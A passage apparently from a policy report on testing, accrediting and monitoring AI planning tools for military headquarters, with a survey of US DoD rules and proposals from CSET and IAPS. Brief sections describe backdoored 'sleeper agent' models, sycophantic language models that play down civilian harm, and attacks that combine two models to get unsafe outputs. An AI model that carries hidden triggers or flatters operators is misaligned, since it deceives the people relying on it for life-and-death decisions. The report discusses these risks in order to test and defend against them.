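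Assessors could estimate what would have happened under the rejected plans. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) takes this approach with patients whose recovery nobody could observe, and it scores them separately from the certain cases because the experts' estimates are imperfect. A staff should likewise score plans with estimated outcomes separately from those with known outcomes. Otherwise a few hundred estimates will outweigh a few dozen known outcomes, and the tool's score will again measure agreement with experts.

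Another method, off-policy evaluation, reweights past decisions to estimate how different choices would have turned out. If commanders in similar situations moved at night a quarter of the time, researchers count each recorded night move four times, so that it also represents the cases where commanders moved by day. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced the choice, and it can't evaluate an option that no commander ever took. Researchers can also compare bold commanders with cautious ones. A bold commander who carries out nine plans in ten will try many that a cautious one would have rejected, and the records show how those plans turned out. The comparison fails if the army gives its bold commanders the hardest sectors.

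In an exercise, unlike in war, the organisers can set up the problem again and play a plan the staff rejected. Even a few dozen replays, with the rejected plans chosen at random, would show whether a tool ranks plans better than chance. The result would still apply only to opponents in an exercise, who know that nobody is going to die.

### Stress and deception

Shadow running tests the tool only in the conditions that occur during the trial, which may be three months of clear skies and little enemy activity. Testers have to create other conditions themselves, which they can do by taking recorded cases with known outcomes, degrading the inputs in a controlled way and running the tool again. The tool will become less accurate, and its stated confidence should fall accordingly.

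Each kind of damage needs its own test:

- **Missing data.** Jamming silences whole areas at once, so deleting reports at random is too gentle. Testers should also remove every report from one region for 20 minutes.
- **Late data.** An aircraft flying at 800 km/h covers about 133 km in ten minutes. Testers should delay some reports without changing anything else and see whether the tool notices their age.
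- **False data.** Decoys and forged reports should agree with one another, as a competent enemy's would.
- **New tactics.** People who play the enemy should have a copy of the tool and every incentive to beat it.

A tool may work with 10% or 40% of its data missing and still fail at 25%. In a separate paper on testing AI, the Department of Defense explains that testers can estimate results between test points only if they can describe how performance varies, which is difficult because there is no theory of machine learning. Testing at many levels of missing data reduces the chance of overlooking such a failure but doesn't eliminate it.

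Where several tools work in sequence, testers should introduce errors at the first tool and measure their effect on the output of the last. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* calls for planting known errors at the points where one agent passes work to another. It also cites an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two language models, but less than 3% of the time with either model alone. Certifying each tool separately is therefore not enough to certify the whole chain.

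Language models need a further check because, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn, they may tell operators what they want to hear, for example by playing down harm to civilians. A tester can submit the same case twice, once with a note that the commander favours plan A. The probability for plan A should be the same both times.

Well-chosen stress tests can also greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur compares tests by how differently a good and a bad system perform on them. If a certain deception fools a bad tool 90% of the time and a good one 10%, a single pass multiplies the odds that the tool is the good one by nine. By Kaur's calculation, routine cases that a bad system gets wrong once in 1,000 and a good one once in 2,000 would need about 4,400 trials without an error to provide as much evidence. A deception that fools every tool doesn't help the buyer choose between them, however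 impressive the demonstration. Testers rarely know in advance how often a deception will fool good and bad tools, so they have to estimate this by trying it on tools of known quality.

No stress test can rule out hidden sabotage. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe "sleeper agents", models tampered with so that they behave normally until a particular trigger appears. Testers could run ten thousand trials without finding the tampering if none of the trials contained the trigger.

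### Trials with and without the tool

A tool that has passed every test so far may still make a staff perform worse, if people follow its mistakes or spend their time reading its output. Testers can check for this by giving similar staffs the same problems and randomly choosing which staffs get the tool. The staffs without it should receive the same hours of training and the plain scoring sheet. Otherwise any gain might come from the training or from having a checklist.

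Such trials are feasible even where errors kill people, as hospitals have shown. Han, Acosta and colleagues reviewed 86 of them in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, and 81% reported a positive main result. That share probably overstates the success rate, because trials with disappointing results are less likely to be published.

If staffs make good decisions 70% of the time without the tool and 80% with it, a trial needs about 290 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer are needed if each staff works both with and without the tool on matched problems, as DARPA did with RAID. An exercise with three staffs making ten decisions each will detect only a very large effect.

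Testers should make some of the recommendations wrong on purpose, as in the aircraft experiments. Otherwise, a very good tool may make too few mistakes in a week to show how people handle them. The software should also record every recommendation an officer rejects, with the reason. An approval rate near 100% may mean that the tool is excellent or that officers are approving recommendations without reading them.

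### Release, monitoring and withdrawal

A release should list only the conditions in which the tool passed. CSET recommends that commanders set the time, place and context in which forces may use such a tool, and that units go through regular certification. For the aircraft tool, a release might cover one region, four aircraft types, one software version and position reports no more than two minutes old. The software can check most of these conditions itself. When a condition fails, it should remove the probability from the screen instead of adding a warning that commanders could ignore, as they reportedly did before the Minab strike.

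*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of medical software, recommends that hospitals suspend a system when required inputs are missing or its performance leaves limits set in advance. A military rule could simply be based on the number of misses. If nine in ten landing times should be within five minutes of the forecast, a batch of 50 will contain five misses on average. A rule to suspend the tool at ten or more misses would stop it wrongly in about one batch in 40 if it were still performing as promised. If the true miss rate had risen from 10% to 25%, the rule would catch the change in the first batch 84% of the time. One storm could also cause ten misses in an afternoon. Suspending the tool until someone has investigated seems right in that case too, because it may not have been tested in those conditions.

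This kind of count works for quantities that people observe every day. A headquarters that carries out one major plan a week would need almost a year to collect 50 outcomes, so it can't rely on outcomes alone to show that its success forecasts have gone wrong. Bad landing times would at least be an early sign that something has changed.

An agent with memory can change even if nobody updates its software. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* suggests keeping a frozen copy of the version that passed and feeding it a sample of live cases. If the two versions' outputs begin to differ, the tool in use has drifted, for better or worse. The monitoring limits should also come from the frozen copy, because a monitor that keeps updating its baseline can miss a slow decline. The paper also recommends setting conditions under which test results expire and naming an owner for any remaining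 uncertainty.

Someone outside the unit that depends on the tool should have the power to suspend it. The staff also has to keep practising without the tool, or the commander will find a reason to ignore a suspension when it matters.

### If the war will not wait

The obvious objection is that an army at war can't spend two years on tests while its enemy fields new software every month. The Pentagon takes this seriously, and asked for the Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) partly to find ways of testing faster. If tired planners produce workable plans half the time and an imperfect tool would do better, delaying the tool will also lead to some deaths.

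The objection holds for the full programme. Five kinds of weather, four levels of jamming and three types of enemy make 60 combinations, and 299 clean trials of each would total nearly 18,000, which no army will run for one tool. The objection is much weaker against a short test, because large faults show up quickly. A tool that fails half the time has a 97% chance of failing at least once in five independent trials. The Toronto program flagged every kidney, so a few healthy patients would have exposed it. About 30 clean trials put the failure rate below 10%, and a unit can gather those in days if the tool predicts a quantity the unit observes every day. Shadow running need not delay operations either, because the staff keeps working as before.

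An army can therefore release each function only for the conditions in which it has passed testing, and widen the permission as results come in. It can also require more evidence where an error would do more harm. Thirty clean trials may be enough for a tanker scheduling tool, since a wrong schedule wastes fuel and can usually be corrected by radio. A 10% failure rate would be intolerable for strikes because they can't be undone.

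In an emergency, a commander may reasonably use a tool outside its tested conditions if the alternative is no plan at all. The order should then record that no evidence supports the displayed probability in those conditions, and the staff should log the outcome as evidence for the next commander. The aircraft tool's landing times might be ready for use within weeks, but its estimate of a whole plan's chance of success would stay hidden until enough plans have ended to score it, which may never happen in a short war.

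## What military test rules require

US rules allow a model to be accepted for one use and refused for another, through a process called verification, validation and accreditation. Showing officers a tool's landing times but hiding its estimate of success would require such a decision. It is less clear whether the newest planning tools have to go through this process.

### Who accepts a model, and for what

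The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024) defines verification, validation and accreditation. Verification checks that a model matches its developer's description and specifications. Validation determines how accurately the model represents the real world for a stated use, and accreditation is the official certification that the model is acceptable for that use. If the Patriot software that misclassified a British Tornado jet as a missile applied its criteria exactly as specified, it could have passed verification and still failed validation.

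The stated use must specify the class of problem, how people will apply the model and what kind of output they will use. If an air force has accredited a simulator for comparing aircraft designs, that accreditation does not cover a battle manager using it to choose a runway. The battle manager needs to know about the next hour, which an average over thousands of fights does not provide, though such an average may be all the design study needs.

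Each military organisation must ensure that the models it uses are accredited, but it can't validate everything in them itself. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately, and each service has the final say on its own forces. But the agency can check an enemy missile's range against intelligence far more easily than it can check whether the enemy will attack the second base, and its approval of "non-U.S. forces and capabilities" could easily seem to cover both.

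The accreditation record must identify the version, the intended use, the acceptance criteria, the sources and dates of the data, the known limitations and whoever made the decision. The instruction sets no minimum number of trials, does not require a comparison with a simpler method, and treats estimates of uncertainty as a useful supplement. This flexibility suits a rule that covers everything from medical models to war simulations, but two headquarters could therefore accredit the same simulator on very different evidence.

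The rule applies to models that support the department's decisions, so it should cover a simulator that calculates a plan's chance of success. The instruction does not make clear whether it also covers language models. The one that refereed fights at the Command and General Staff College did the job of a combat model, although its developers had built it to generate text. Since accreditation depends on the use, the sensible reading is that anyone who uses a language model to predict battles should have it accredited for that.

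### Stricter rules for simulators that replace live tests

Testers can't bomb an air base to test a tool, so they may simulate the attack. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) applies when a simulation replaces live data needed for an operational test, which examines whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions.

The manual is much closer to good statistical practice than the general instruction is. Testers may not validate a model with data used to create, fit or train it. That would rule out the 84% success rate of Dupuy's model and the close fits to Kursk as evidence of validity. Testers must also work out in advance how much data they need, and the test agency can accredit the simulation only for conditions the validation covered.

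Reports must include estimates of both systematic and random error. For the simulator in the first section, the managers would have to estimate how much the missing attacks on the second base could change the 91.2% result.

The manual's rules are weakest when no live data exist. Testers may then extrapolate from physical laws, which works well for fuel and flight times. They may also use expert review or comparison with a more detailed model, but for an enemy's decisions these methods only show that the simulation agrees with experts or other software. Under the manual, missing live data may prevent accreditation. If test agencies applied that strictly, few simulations would qualify to predict who wins a battle.

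Under these stricter requirements, testers who use a simulator in place of a live test of a planning tool have to quantify its errors. But only the looser instruction clearly applies when the same simulator runs inside the tool and produces the percentage that a commander sees.

### The manual for AI excludes the newest planners

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test AI-enabled systems under operational conditions. It appears to cover software that only advises, because its definition of AI includes systems that make predictions or recommendations. However, one line on its scope refers to algorithms that enable "autonomous decision-making", which could be read to exclude such software.

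A more important limit is that the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI or "other advanced types" until test procedures for them mature. That excludes the language models in COA-GPT and Thunderforge, as well as policies that learn inside a simulator. It leaves mainly supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples, as many image-recognition programs do. A tool could therefore contain a program for finding tanks that the manual covers and a language model for planning the attack on them that it does not. (Test plans must nevertheless account for hallucinations, a fault usually associated with generative AI.)

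The exclusion doesn't exempt a language model from all testing. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the general policy for operational tests of systems the department acquires, and the February 2025 guidebook on AI gives non-binding advice on tests during development. But testers of a language-model planner still lack the detailed procedures that apply to an image recogniser. The manual may also not apply to a prototype on trial in an exercise if the department has not yet acquired it through a channel the manual covers.

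For the tools it does cover, the manual requires much of what the previous section recommended. Testers must keep an independent set of cases that the developers never see, including unfamiliar conditions and erroneous inputs. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour. The programme needs a plan for monitoring the tool after release and criteria for when to test it again.

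The rules leave two gaps that matter for forecasts. The independent set must have "no common instance" with the data the developers used, but two moments a minute apart in the same exercise are arguably different instances, so testers could comply without withholding whole exercises. The set may also consist entirely of synthetic data, in which case a good score could again mean only that one program's output matches another's.

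The other gap is that the manual's example metrics, which are accuracy, precision and recall, don't measure calibration. The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions. Of the 100 supply convoys in the previous section, 85 arrived on time. A tool that gave every convoy an 85% chance and one that gave every convoy 99% would both be 85% accurate by this definition. But their Brier scores would be 0.128 and 0.147, and a commander who believed the second tool would prepare for one late convoy instead of 15. Testers may add metrics to suit the mission, so they could measure calibration, but the manual's examples wouldn't prompt them to.

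### Does the directive on autonomous weapons apply?

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) is the best-known US rule on military AI, but it applies only to weapon systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that it does not cover tools that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. This seems right for planning software in a headquarters. Software built into a weapon is different, because the directive includes finding and prioritising targets among the possible functions of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets a person has selected.

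Here is how the rules would apply to the parts of a typical tool:

| Part of the tool | General simulation instruction | AI test manual | Weapons directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator that estimates success | Yes | If it is part of an AI-enabled system | No |
| Image recogniser trained on labelled pictures | Unclear | Yes | Only as part of a weapon system |
| Planner trained by reinforcement learning | Unclear | Excluded | Only as part of a weapon system |
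| Language model that writes plans | Unclear | Excluded | Only as part of a weapon system |

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that the software linking sensors, decisions and weapons should count as a weapon system in its own right, which would change the last column of the table. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a more limited update of the directive's definitions.

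Extending the directive would add a valuable requirement that weapons work as expected against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which a test on old records can't show. It would not necessarily add approval by senior officials, because the directive requires that review for many autonomous weapons but exempts semi-autonomous ones. If officials classed a planning tool as semi-autonomous because a person still selects each target, the tool would have to pass the tests but not the senior review.

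The text may already have changed. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, ordered an update by 3 September and a review every year after that. The 2023 exclusion is therefore worth checking against the latest version.

### Britain, NATO, China and Israel

Britain's main rule, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, was published by the Ministry of Defence in November 2024. It applies to systems that use AI, whether or not they are weapons, so it covers a language model that drafts plans. It assigns responsibility to named senior officers and requires projects to assess and manage the risks of their AI. It avoids the gap in the American rules, but it deals mainly with responsibilities and processes, so a project still has to decide what would count as a reliable forecast.

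In 2021, NATO's members agreed on principles for the responsible use of AI. The principle on reliability, worded almost the same as the American one that Directive 3000.09 repeats, calls for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. It doesn't specify a test procedure or a pass mark. NATO bought a version of Maven in 2025, so its staffs now need more specific guidance.

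China and Israel do not appear to have published comparable rules for advisory tools. The public evidence consists of individual tests, such as the Chinese trial against five officers and the Israeli check of several hundred names from Lavender. Either country may have strict internal rules, but outsiders can't tell whether those tests met them.

### Fewer testers and shorter deadlines

The office that wrote the two American test manuals has since lost half its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut the office from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

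The cut left fewer people to check whether programmes follow the manuals, which did not change. For programmes on its oversight list, the office approves the plan for using simulations, reviews the validation plans and analyses the results independently. For the rest, the decision lies mainly with test agencies such as those of the individual services. These agencies are separate from the office buying the tool but may belong to the same service. The Department of Defense reasonably requires them to protect validation reports that reveal a weakness an enemy could exploit, so outsiders can seldom judge the agencies' work or tell a carefully tested tool from an untested one.

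Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 put further pressure on testing. It called for the department to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it set up a board that could waive non-statutory requirements. It also said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning that a model may not fully do what its users intend. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* adds that vendors had to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and that the order implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

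The 30-day target is hard to reconcile with the test rules. For a programme on the oversight list, managers must submit the validation plan for a simulation at least 30 days before the test begins. Even if they submit it on the day a model comes out, the review leaves no time for the test within the target. The board might waive that deadline because it comes from a manual, but federal law separately requires operational tests for major programmes.

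Frequent replacement causes a further problem because each accreditation covers only one version. If a new model arrives every 60 days and each takes 45 days to test, a headquarters that always uses the newest model will be using an untested version three quarters of the time. If it waits for the test results, it will adopt each model 45 days after it arrives.

The Pentagon has serious reasons to move quickly. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) cites surging demand for AI across the national security agencies and the need to adapt the best commercial technology. The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine, which it approved without announcement in April 2026, refers to the speed of future wars and to enemies' progress in AI. A newer model may also be better than the one it replaces, and slow approval would then keep the worse one in use.

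Officials also deny that speed means giving up control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a Pentagon statement that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A tool that initiated the use of weapons would no longer be only advisory, so the directive on autonomous weapons could apply. The doctrine acknowledges that such systems need clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

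On the day of that report, the Pentagon announced that it would field AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, described the tools as a network of AI agents. If those agents rely on language models, as most current ones do, the AI test manual excludes them.

Trump's June memorandum calls for tests of security and reliability, according to *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Small Wars Journal (2026) also lists contract terms to stop vendors from disabling critical systems without federal approval. Those terms protect a headquarters from losing its software during an operation, but not from a bad forecast. Another clause makes commanders accountable for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, but not for the quality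 of predictions.

Critics think these assurances are weak. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, criticizes the memorandum for its "lip service" to constitutional rights. Rosen and Anderson-Samways raise a concern more directly relevant to forecasts, that the commercial models inside these tools may not have been tested enough for security and reliability.

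Some tests would fit the Pentagon's timetable. Testers already have instructions in the AI manual to automate as much as they can. A headquarters with a reserve of past cases whose outcomes are known could run the old and new models on them in a day and reject an update that made the forecasts worse. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also notes that a failed test of an AI system often carries less risk to life than a failed test of a crewed one, so safety rules for testing could be more flexible. This is especially true of a planning tool whose output nobody acts on. Someone still has to collect the outcomes and keep the developers away from the reserved cases, and the Pentagon has cut the office with the most experience of supervising such work.

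As a more permanent arrangement, section 1533 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a team from across the department to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. They want more money for testing in the meantime, because forces are already using the tools.

### What CSET and IAPS would add

CSET's recommendations mostly concern the people and units that use a tool. For example, it would require operators involved in lethal operations to pass examinations suited to their role. The AI manual calls for testing whether representative users can understand the system and notice when it goes wrong. A tool can pass that test with well-trained users and then go to an officer who has never seen it fail. Examinations would help address this problem if they included wrong recommendations for the officer to catch.

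The manual provides for retesting when the software, its data or the threat changes. CSET also proposes certifying each unit regularly, which would show if half the trained staff had moved to other posts, even when the software had not changed. This seems worthwhile for units that plan strikes, though a heavy certification schedule could take time from the exercises that produce the best evidence.

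CSET also wants an officer in each unit to record AI failures and user mistakes, much as the services already report accidents. Testers already have to document unexpected results, but a designated officer would make reports more likely to continue after release. To help judge reliability, the record must also include how often the unit used the tool, because twelve failures in 100 forecasts would otherwise look the same as twelve in 10,000. An incident record would also omit wrong forecasts that nobody noticed.

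Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), focus on purchasing and accountability. They would make one named person accountable for each engagement that relies on AI recommendations, require operators to review every AI-generated target at each stage, and subject the tools to legal review as a means or method of warfare. Current rules already require that testers have access to developers' models and training data. IAPS would add a Pentagon-wide standard for tools that resist manipulation, follow their users' intent and produce a readable record of their reasoning.

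A common standard would be clearly better than letting each programme choose its own, and it would cover the language models that the AI manual leaves out. The reasoning record is less dependable, because a language model can give a persuasive explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer. IAPS specifies that the record must be faithful, but testers have no reliable general way to confirm that it is.

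The proposed standard also includes little about whether forecasts come true. A tool can do exactly what its commander intends, resist every attempt at manipulation and still give a 90% chance of success to plans that succeed 60% of the time. The Pentagon could use its contracts to require that vendors log every probability their tools display and that the test agency, not the vendor, score those probabilities against the outcomes.
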